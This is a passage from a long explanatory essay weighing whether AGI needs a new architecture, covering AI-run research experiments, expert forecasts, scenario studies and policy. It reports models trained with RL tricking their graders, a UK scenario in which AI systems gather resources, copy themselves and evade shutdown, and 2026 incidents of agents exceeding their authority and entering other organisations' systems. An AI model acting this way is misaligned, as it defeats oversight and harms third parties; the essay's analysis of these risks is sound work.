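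The estimate exceeds the 1.7 in Anthropic's own documentation for Haiku 5.5 because it includes unreleased models. It has serious weaknesses, since the index behind it favours tasks with easily checked answers and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In informal polls, employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest model, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking much of the rest. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help competitors speed up. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

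### Two rejected papers

AI does best at the parts of research that have a clear target. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from reproducing about 20% of the results on a test of published research in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. AI systems have also improved algorithms and sped up the training of small models. METR (2026) cautioned in July that it is hard to compare such contributions with the human effort involved, and that people mostly report the successes.

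Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the less structured parts of research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computation for experiments and web access. The human researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

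The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, but they showed poor judgement. They tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent, even though their own automatic reviews had never recommended acceptance. When a review found a flaw in the design, they usually added a caveat instead of running a better experiment.

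Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so a poor harness probably wasn't the main cause. Newer models may do better. Even so, the experiment is a much more direct test of the work needed to find a new design than a count of delegated tasks is.

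### When research would accelerate itself

A faster pace today doesn't guarantee a faster one tomorrow, because good ideas may get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the feedback would outweigh this. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computation stay fixed. In their basic model, this requires

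a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. The effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the rate of new improvements is a, the effect of AI capability on that rate is b, and the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability is c. If a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8, then a + bc is 0.8, and growth gradually slows unless people add more staff or chips. If better models raise b to 0.9, a + bc becomes 1.12 and growth speeds up.

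Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each additional point on the ECI makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. The index gains 14 points a year, so 9% a point compounds to a 3.3-fold annual gain in productivity, and 15% to a sevenfold one. The shortfall is large, but they describe the estimate as rough and think the effect has been growing. They published the estimate before METR's November report, which suggests a stronger effect than many researchers had expected.

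Even fully automating AI research would not settle the question. A company with AI researchers could still run short of data or of computing power for experiments. Progress might also remain narrow if AI became very good at improving test scores and other measurable targets without getting better at most economically valuable work.

These limits especially affect the search for a new design. An AI system can easily propose a network, train a small version and measure its loss, which provides the clear target that current agents need. But small tests can miss the most valuable ideas, because a design's advantage may grow with scale, as the transformer's did over the LSTM. An agent would have to recognise when a modest early lead justifies a very expensive test, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were worst at judging which results deserved more effort. Present models are more likely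 to help people find the next design, by running many more experiments, than to find it alone.

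## Expert surveys, forecasts and arguments from history

No experiment has yet shown whether scaled-up language models can reach AGI, so both sides of the dispute appeal to what experts expect. Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies.

### What 76% of respondents doubted

AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research, and 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

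The survey had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% figure comes from roughly 150 to 260 people. That is enough to show that doubt was common, but people who choose to answer questions about AGI may not be typical of the field.

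The phrase "current AI approaches" could mean larger pretrained models alone, those models plus RL and long reasoning, or machine learning as a whole. Because the question was about "scaling up" these approaches, someone who expected language models to reach AGI after one more added training stage could reasonably have answered "very unlikely". Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with "large language models". Its headline also goes further than the answers do, because a method that is insufficient alone can still be a large part of what eventually works.

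Many respondents probably wanted more than another training stage. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. It is unclear how they would count a language model that uses a proof checker as a tool.

In *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, who led the study, told Brodsky that models could solve olympiad problems but still failed at simple arithmetic. She also acknowledged that people mean different things by AGI. Rossi works at IBM, which is developing a hybrid of neural networks and explicit rules. Academics also have an interest in alternatives to scaling, because few universities can afford the computation that scaling requires.

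AAAI's panel worked on the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. Since then, models working in ordinary language have won olympiad gold medals, and GPT-6 Astra has learned to play unfamiliar games. These results weaken doubts about whether models can reason more than doubts about whether they can retain what they learn. If AAAI repeated the question, some people might answer differently without having changed their minds about scale, because "current approaches" now include methods that some of them would have called new in 2024.

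### Dates for AGI

In other surveys, respondents estimate when AGI will arrive, and small changes in a question's wording can move the answer by decades. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, the median had been 2060. In the same 2023 survey, the median date for when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

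The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting, runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters earned that name through unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, but the evidence that their skill lasts comes from geopolitics, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that

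- outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of happening. If it does happen, the median forecasts give a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. This is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people. The experts also gave, on average, a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, so they expect very large effects well before AGI.

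FRI revised its first report after critics pointed out that it had treated predictions of how panellists would vote as probabilities of the outcomes. Readers discuss this episode under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question avoids the mistake by asking for the probability of a definite event.

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much faster progress. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives the April median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, moved its forecasts slightly earlier and stated the condition attached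 to them more clearly.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI experts, May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 50% by 2050 |
| FRI superforecasters, May 2026 | The same | The same | 50% by 2047 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Not clearly stated | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Not clearly stated | 50% by mid-2030 |
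| Brendan Halstead of AI Futures, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Progress goes as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030 |

Much of the gap comes from different definitions. An Automated Coder has to do one kind of work at one company, while FRI's AGI has to outperform good lawyers, accountants and managers as well. AI Futures also leaves out the possibility that governments slow AI down, which FRI's panellists had to allow for.

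That explains only part of the gap, because AI Futures also forecasts an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a standard at least as high as FRI's. It expects automated coders to speed up the research needed to build such an AI. In three-quarters of his simulations, Halstead allows at most two, five or ten years between the two milestones. The groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about how much AI will accelerate AI research, and there is still little evidence about that.

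Neither group assumes in its forecasts that present methods are enough. A panellist who chose 2050 may expect two new designs before then, and AI Futures extrapolates trends that already include the gains from RL.

### A forecast worked through

AI Futures' preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If they work u times as fast with AI as without it, the simple version assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that u was 2 in August 2026, that u − 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a u of 20. The time left is then

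5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

which points to about May 2028. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value for u. Starting from there would delay the date to spring 2030, as would keeping u at 2 and doubling the interval to ten months. With both changes, the date moves to early 2034.

Estimates of u depend heavily on surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. METR regards similar polls as very weak evidence. Kokotajlo finds it reassuring that two other methods, based on revenue and METR's time horizons, give about the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the group admits its members may have unconsciously picked values that fit their existing views.

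### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) have tended to underestimate AI. In an earlier exercise, they predicted the best scores on three benchmarks by June 2025. Domain experts gave probabilities of only 21%, 25% and 44% to the actual results, and superforecasters underestimated progress even more (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). An event with a 25% chance should happen one time in four, so these three misses are weak evidence of a tendency to underestimate, especially as the same improvement in models contributed to all three. In a separate study of biological risk, however, most experts expected AI to cross a critical threshold no earlier than 2030, and it did so in early 2025.

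The 2026 panel may have repeated the error. The median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The same experts gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If it doubled every seven months from the May figure, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, though METR might lack tasks long enough to confirm it.

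By contrast, the AI Futures group predicted faster progress than has occurred. Its members estimate that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, their scenario from April 2025. That error is small for such a detailed forecast, but they chose the measures and graded themselves. They count public concern about AI as their biggest error, and China has not merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted. Lifland distrusted the group's earlier model, which predicted a milestone similar to the Automated Coder for December 2028. He chose 2030 instead, and now thinks that date looks more accurate.

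These records concern progress over a year or two, and nobody has a record of predicting AGI itself. Individual forecasters also change their estimates in response to news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Experts also disagree widely, which median forecasts don't show. In 2025, FRI asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. The most confident quarter gave at least 81% and the least confident quarter at most 30%.

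### What the people building AI claim

Sutskever made the best-known case for new ideas in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said the field was returning to an "age of research", according to The Decoder. He argued that every company had followed the recipe of adding data and computation because it worked so reliably, but that text for pretraining is finite. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do.

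Sutskever's main evidence is how well people learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, so he argues that some principle must make such learning possible. He allows that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think. He imagines a superintelligence that starts work like a gifted 15-year-old and learns each job by doing it. He has ideas about the missing principle but won't disclose them, so nobody outside his company can test them.

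Altman's remark about a new architecture is weaker evidence than Marcus suggested in March 2026, when he presented it as a concession that AGI needs breakthroughs beyond scaling. Altman had been asked which part of AI was as undervalued as OpenAI was in 2016. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him as replying, "I bet there is another new architecture to find". Altman added that models were finally smart enough to help find it, which Marcus's quotation shortens to a bracketed "with AI's help". He was advising students on what to work on, and he didn't say that AGI depended on their success.

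Altman's other statements don't fit Marcus's reading either. In February, possibly in the same talk, he told student programmers at Stanford that current sophomores, who should graduate in 2028, would "graduate into a world with AGI in it", according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). At a later Stanford event, he said that betting against the scaling of LLMs "feels quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said more bluntly in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models are "going to go to AGI". Marcus is right only that Altman doesn't consider the transformer the best possible design.

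The Decoder reports that Amodei of Anthropic has made remarks similar to Altman's defence of scaling. Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI to need both large models and one or two breakthroughs, although Marcus lists him among those who have abandoned scaling.

OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to believe that larger models will be worth the cost. Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion on the belief that something else is needed, and Marcus's reputation depends on the same belief. Google can afford to pursue both, so Hassabis has less at stake. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight, and Dubach treats Altman's remark as one because OpenAI has invested so heavily in transformers. But Altman was also promoting OpenAI's models as tools for finding the next design.

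### How long until the next breakthrough?

Even if AGI needs a new design, researchers might find one soon. In a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander used the age of the last breakthrough to estimate when the next one would come. He applied Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more.

The rule assumes that we are at a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs, so the share of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. If T years have passed, the wait will last more than t further years only if that share is below T/(T + t). The probability of this is

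P(wait > t) = T / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of finding an equally important advance within three years is 3/(9+3), or 25%. The same calculation gives very different answers for other milestones on Alexander's list.

| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chains of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
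| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Multilayer neural network (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

Which row applies depends on how much has to change. Alexander reads LeCun as rejecting LLMs but keeping deep learning, which suggests nine years. He reads Marcus as wanting to combine deep learning with something else, which suggests sixteen years. A sceptic who thinks the missing idea is as basic as the multilayer network could accept Alexander's formula and still expect to wait decades.

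The formula also gives the same results as assuming that breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and that every rate was equally plausible beforehand. Statisticians often start instead from the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to low rates. The chance of seeing no breakthrough over a given period then becomes the square root of its previous value. This lowers the chance of a breakthrough within three years from 25% to 13% and raises the median wait from nine years to 27.

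Nine years of waiting can't show which assumption is better. Alexander's own list gives some support to low rates, since 43 years separate the multilayer network from modern deep learning on it. He argues that growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for new ideas getting harder to find, and that AI will soon add to that number, so he expects the next advance to come sooner than the formula implies.

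The advance must also supply what AGI lacks. If only half of the breakthroughs as important as the transformer would do so, the original formula's 25% falls to 14%. If AGI instead needs two breakthroughs of that importance, the upper end of Hassabis's estimate, the chance of both within three years is about 6%, and the median wait is about 22 years. Alexander only meant to show that needing a new paradigm is no reason to dismiss AGI as remote. A chance of 6% to 25% within three years supports that point, but not his further claim that the delay would probably be insignificant.

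That claim assumes that new methods will take over wherever LLMs stop improving and continue progress at the same rate. Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have. He points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and companies now have the computers. Reasoning models fit this account fairly well. Gains from larger pretraining runs had shrunk by late 2024, but progress continued through RL with hardly a pause. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index then sped up, so a forecast based on the old trend would have been too low.

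But RL was an added stage that kept everything the network had already learned. A different design might have to relearn most of it, and its advantage might appear only in very expensive tests. The history also includes long periods when no new method took over. AAAI's report describes several "winters", when AI researchers had promised too much and other computer scientists were sceptical of the field. Developers today have far more money and more ideas to try, but a stall in LLMs could drive away the investors who fund the search for new methods. Alexander's extrapolation is therefore safer if the next advance is another training stage than if it is a different design, which could easily take several years to catch up.

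## Scenario studies: what risk remains without a breakthrough

Forecasters mostly ask when AI will reach a certain level of ability. How much harm it does before then also depends on who has the models, what people let them do, and how well others can defend themselves. Researchers explore combinations of these factors in scenario studies, which describe several possible futures in detail without predicting which will happen.

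### How researchers build scenarios

A recent example is the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which policymakers can use to test their plans. The team started with six factors that it considered both important and highly uncertain:

- capability, or how fast AI improves and at what
- distribution, or how many companies and countries have leading models, and who can use them
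- security, or whether AI stays under control and how well malicious users can exploit it
- adoption, or how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it
- labour displacement
- global cooperation

Each of the six factors has a scale from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations (5⁶). The team did not have to examine them all, because it reworked a set of scenarios from 2023. It had built that set from five factors with two extreme values each, giving 32 combinations. It removed the self-contradictory ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

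The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar method with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. Ruling out one combination of answers to two questions eliminates a quarter of the sets, so the researchers could quickly discard most of them and group the rest into a few scenarios.

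The Centre's researchers ruled out an AI arms race as unrealistic unless AI had automated much of AI research. They also treated misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions, as a lesser concern without such automation. Because they assumed that slow progress largely protects against both dangers, their study can't test whether it does. They also left out some safer futures, in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. They didn't think such futures unlikely, but considered misuse more relevant to policymakers.

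Neither organisation gives probabilities. The Government Office for Science argues that calculation can't remove uncertainty when even the range of outcomes is unknown. Its scenarios also overlap, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. A detailed story is also unlikely to come true in full. If it has ten independent details, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only 11%. The Centre considered assigning likelihoods but decided to concentrate on the decisions that might lead to each future.

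Readers therefore can't infer a 40% chance of a slowdown from its appearance in two of the UK's five scenarios. But a government with a limited budget still needs some view of the odds to decide how much to spend on each danger, and officials will use their own if the study doesn't supply one.

### The five futures

The UK team grouped its scenarios by the pace of AI progress before 2030. Progress slows in the first two, continues in the next two and accelerates sharply in Take-Off. A higher security score means less harm from malfunctions and misuse.

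| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are judgements, so they can't prove that one factor causes another. But they show that the team could imagine a slow future (Open Frontier) that was much less secure than a faster one (Augmented Growth). A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than the models of 2026.

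In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does by the end of the decade. The team attributes this to scaling existing architectures, more efficient algorithms and better surrounding software. Progress without a new design could therefore lead to any of the first four scenarios, including those in which AI stalls and those in which it changes most office work.

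### Similar slowdowns, different harm

The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios involve almost the same technology, and progress slows after 2028 in both. By 2030, AI outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity but struggles with open-ended tasks and with retaining skills learnt after deployment. Progress slows in Slow Burn because of scarce computation, too little data for specialised work and the limits of current architectures. In Open Frontier, it slows because international conflict disrupts the supply of chips.

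AI causes much more harm in Open Frontier than in Slow Burn. In Slow Burn, AI-assisted cyberattacks are common, but defenders use AI to find and fix software flaws and generally keep pace. Agents sometimes surprise their operators, for example by deleting documents. In Open Frontier, attackers run automated campaigns that last for weeks, and defenders usually fall behind. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems altogether, and some of these systems gather resources, run many coordinated copies of themselves and evade shutdown.

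Access to models explains part of the difference. In Open Frontier, open-weight models come close to the best closed models, and most businesses use them because they are cheaper to run. A company can monitor how people use its closed model and cut off an attacker, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can retrain that model to remove its safeguards. Businesses in Open Frontier also give AI more autonomy, so a mistaken or hijacked agent can do more damage. In Slow Burn, legal liability, unreliable systems and public opposition make businesses more cautious.

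These differences multiply. Suppose open models doubled the number of attacks, weaker defences doubled the share that succeeded, and greater autonomy doubled the damage from each success. Total harm would be eight times as great, even if AI itself did not improve.

The comparison can't show which assumption matters most, because the team changed five of the six scores at once. Cuts to safety research can't explain the difference in outcomes, since they occur in both scenarios. The balance between attack and defence is probably the most important assumption for security. Defenders can download open models too, and if they had kept pace with attackers in Open Frontier, wide access would have done much less harm.

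### Other routes to harm

The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) include one in which progress plateaus. In that scenario, developers run out of good text, and synthetic data disappoints. Models trained with RL learn to trick the programs that grade them, and investors lose interest. In 2027, the leading company tries one last training run, with five times as much computation as any public model has used.

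The story then has two endings. In A Bright Winter, the run brings only modest gains and AI shares crash. Cheap and useful products survive, people have time to adapt, and large organisations strengthen their defences against cybercrime. In Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds, and four months later a competitor releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good. Outsiders remove its safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm small companies and local governments.

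The violent ending follows a late success of scaling, so it isn't evidence that a plateau is dangerous. If anything, the pair suggests that a true plateau would be safer. Özcan and colleagues describe a plateau in which progress levels off and funding dries up by late 2026, but the best models kept improving that year and the largest technology companies invested more than ever. A plateau could still come later, for much the same reasons as in the story.

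Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society slowly even if models improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they argue that a new method affects society only after developers turn it into products and organisations change how they work. High-stakes uses take longest because failures are hard to foresee. For example, Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tests were far too easy because one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

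Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to loss of control. Organisations normally trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They worry more about inequality, concentrated power and damage to democracy.

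Narayanan and Kapoor describe this future as the median outcome but give no probabilities, because they see no similar past events or precise model from which to calculate them. They also leave out military AI, where secrecy and rivalry could weaken the checks they rely on. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, objects that gradual early effects don't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, because a slow start is compatible with either view.

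A short story published online describes the opposite problem, in which people adopt AI far too quickly. Companies replace architects, air traffic controllers and other experts with mediocre systems to satisfy investors. As the experts disappear, fewer people can recognise the systems' mistakes. Technology companies control most of the media and drown out criticism. Finally, an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war. The author thinks this scenario is very unlikely, partly because the public would resist long before then, but finds it more plausible than the usual stories about a superintelligence taking over. The scenario requires only modest improvements in AI, as long as trust in the systems grows faster than their ability.

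The story and the essay differ over whether organisations withdraw systems that work badly. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of self-driving cars with social media helps to show when they would. After a car crash, people can usually tell whose product failed, and makers of self-driving cars with poor safety records have lost licences and business. It is much harder to trace a social problem to one company's recommendation algorithm, and social media companies have arguably given safety too little attention. AI is likely to do the most lasting damage where its failures are hard to see or harm someone other than the buyer.

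### Is slower progress safer?

The simplest argument for a slower path is that it gives people more time. Regulators can study one generation of models before the next arrives, and researchers can learn to detect deception in systems that are still too weak to do much damage. A slowdown would also make Take-Off, the worst of the UK scenarios, less likely, because that scenario depends on AI that automates AI research and then improves very rapidly.

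JustisMills, a writer on LessWrong, argued in 2024 that a shortage of human-written text limits how far language models can advance beyond people. On this view, because models learn by imitating that text, they may also reason in fairly human ways, which would make them easier to understand and predict than a machine that had developed independently.

The growth of reinforcement learning (RL) has weakened both premises. RL can keep improving a model after the supply of text runs out, at least where software can check the answers. It also rewards results regardless of how the model reaches them, so a language model may find methods that no person would use, including ways to fool the grader.

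The argument remains somewhat persuasive because developers still start with human text and, in the experiments described earlier, plain RL mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do. But RL has had its largest effects in mathematics and programming, and programming skill is also useful for cyberattacks. A model's resemblance to people is also only limited reassurance, since human text contains plenty of fraud and manipulation.

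A slowdown at the frontier could also make dangerous models more widely available, because competitors would catch up. While the best models keep improving, a developer can give defenders early access to each one so they can prepare before attackers have anything similar. If the best models stop improving, that head start eventually disappears. But defenders also get more time to deal with a set of threats that has stopped growing. The net effect depends on whether they use that time.

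Slower progress might not reduce the risks. The Government Office for Science warns that it could leave institutions more exposed to a sudden breakthrough later, and lower investment could mean less safety research as well as less capable AI. A slower path lowers the risk from an AI that improves itself rapidly, but it lowers the risk of misuse only if people use the delay to prepare.

### What present systems can already do

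In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that slow adoption offers little protection from misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. The danger depends instead on whether the technology helps attackers more than defenders.

In cybersecurity, they expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. Security researchers have had "superhuman" tools for years, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone could download many of these tools, and they became a standard part of defence. Defenders also have fuller access to their own systems than attackers.

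But finding a flaw protects users only once someone writes a fix and they install it. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install fixes. If attackers need 40 days to learn to exploit a newly announced flaw, the hospital is safe. If AI cuts that to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, even if AI also helps the software's maker write the fix faster. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are at real risk, and that the transition will not be smooth by default.

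The evidence on biology is more reassuring, though limited. In February 2026, a team led by Shen Zhou Hong published a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. About half could use language models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. About four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful.

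People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, though chance could explain the gap. The team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a harmful effect) to 2.6. The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology tests did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in the summer of 2025. It can't rule out a moderate benefit, a larger one from the much stronger models of late 2026, or more help for people who already have laboratory skills.

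Harm can also be unintended. In 2026, leading developers disclosed several cases in which their AI agents had exceeded their authority and entered other organisations' systems. These agents ran on the current kind of language model, so this risk doesn't depend on a new design.

The incidents also show a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's account. They think AI's risks arise mainly when organisations deploy it, and they expect developers to catch bad behaviour in testing. But in some of these cases agents did damage during testing, before any customer had decided to trust them, because they could reach outside systems from the test environment. That doesn't make a takeover likely, since the developers found out what had happened and isolating test systems better is a fairly ordinary engineering problem.

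RAND (2026), an American policy research organisation, says damaging incidents may become persistent as companies connect agents to complex economic and technical systems. It suggests judging AI by its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption. By that standard, a country could adopt AI faster than its rivals and still gain less from it.

### Losing influence gradually

People might also lose control over important decisions without an attack or dramatic accident. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI took over these roles, people could lose much of their bargaining power, even if they kept their formal rights.

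Competition would drive the process. A company that let AI make quicker and cheaper decisions would take business from one that waited for people, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. The changes could also reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer needed many workers could use their wealth to influence laws in ways that made it easier to replace still more workers. All of this could happen even if nobody wanted it and no AI system sought power.

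Similarly, in Transformation Economy, the UK scenario in which AI replaces the most workers without a sudden acceleration, people still approve major decisions but override AI less and less. In a real organisation, a falling override rate would be hard to interpret. If officials rejected 20% of an AI system's recommendations one year and 2% a few years later, the system might have improved, or the officials might have stopped checking. The organisation could find out by having people decide a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's answer. That would take time, so a company or agency under pressure to save money might well drop it.

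Critics reply that people with faithful AI systems could use them to notice the problem and defend their interests. A voter might ask an AI adviser which law would weaken her position, and shareholders might use their own systems to check the managers' systems. Kulveit and colleagues answer that giving each person a faithful assistant doesn't solve a problem caused by competition. Even if every company followed its owners' wishes perfectly, competition might still pressure companies to remove people from their decisions.

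Narayanan and Kapoor disagree at an earlier step. They predict that people will spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI should do and supervising it, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. This is plausible while mistakes are frequent and expensive, but less so as reliability improves, because each hour of supervision then prevents fewer errors. They also think slow, cumulative damage to society is extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

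How far the process could go without a breakthrough depends on what present methods can achieve. In Slow Burn, skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and judgements about values, so they keep much of their bargaining power. If scaling produces AI that can do most remote work, Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies much more strongly, even though its network may still be an ordinary transformer.

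### What sceptics and believers both recommend

The main policy dispute is over who should have access to the most capable models. Many people who expect superintelligence want to restrict access. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such limits are brittle, because a single leak or a cheaper training method could defeat them. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They would usually make models more widely available, but admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

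Kapoor and Narayanan still name three measures that both camps support: transparency requirements for developers, audits, and legal protection for researchers who test models for safety problems. Their earlier essay adds early warning systems, compulsory reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. These measures would be useful whether AI turned out to be an ordinary technology or something far more dangerous.

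Stronger defences have similarly broad appeal. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps whether or not the customer used AI. Governments can pay for security testing at hospitals and power companies that can't afford it. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* allows that Kapoor and Narayanan's policy conclusions may be correct, but for the opposite reason, because if AI is unlike anything before it, it is especially important not to slow down defenders.

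Agreement has led to little action. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan could point to no concrete US federal measures on the three proposals that both camps supported. They suspect that resilience gets neglected because legislators have to fund it and many agencies have to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies.

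## Pollution of the environment and of information

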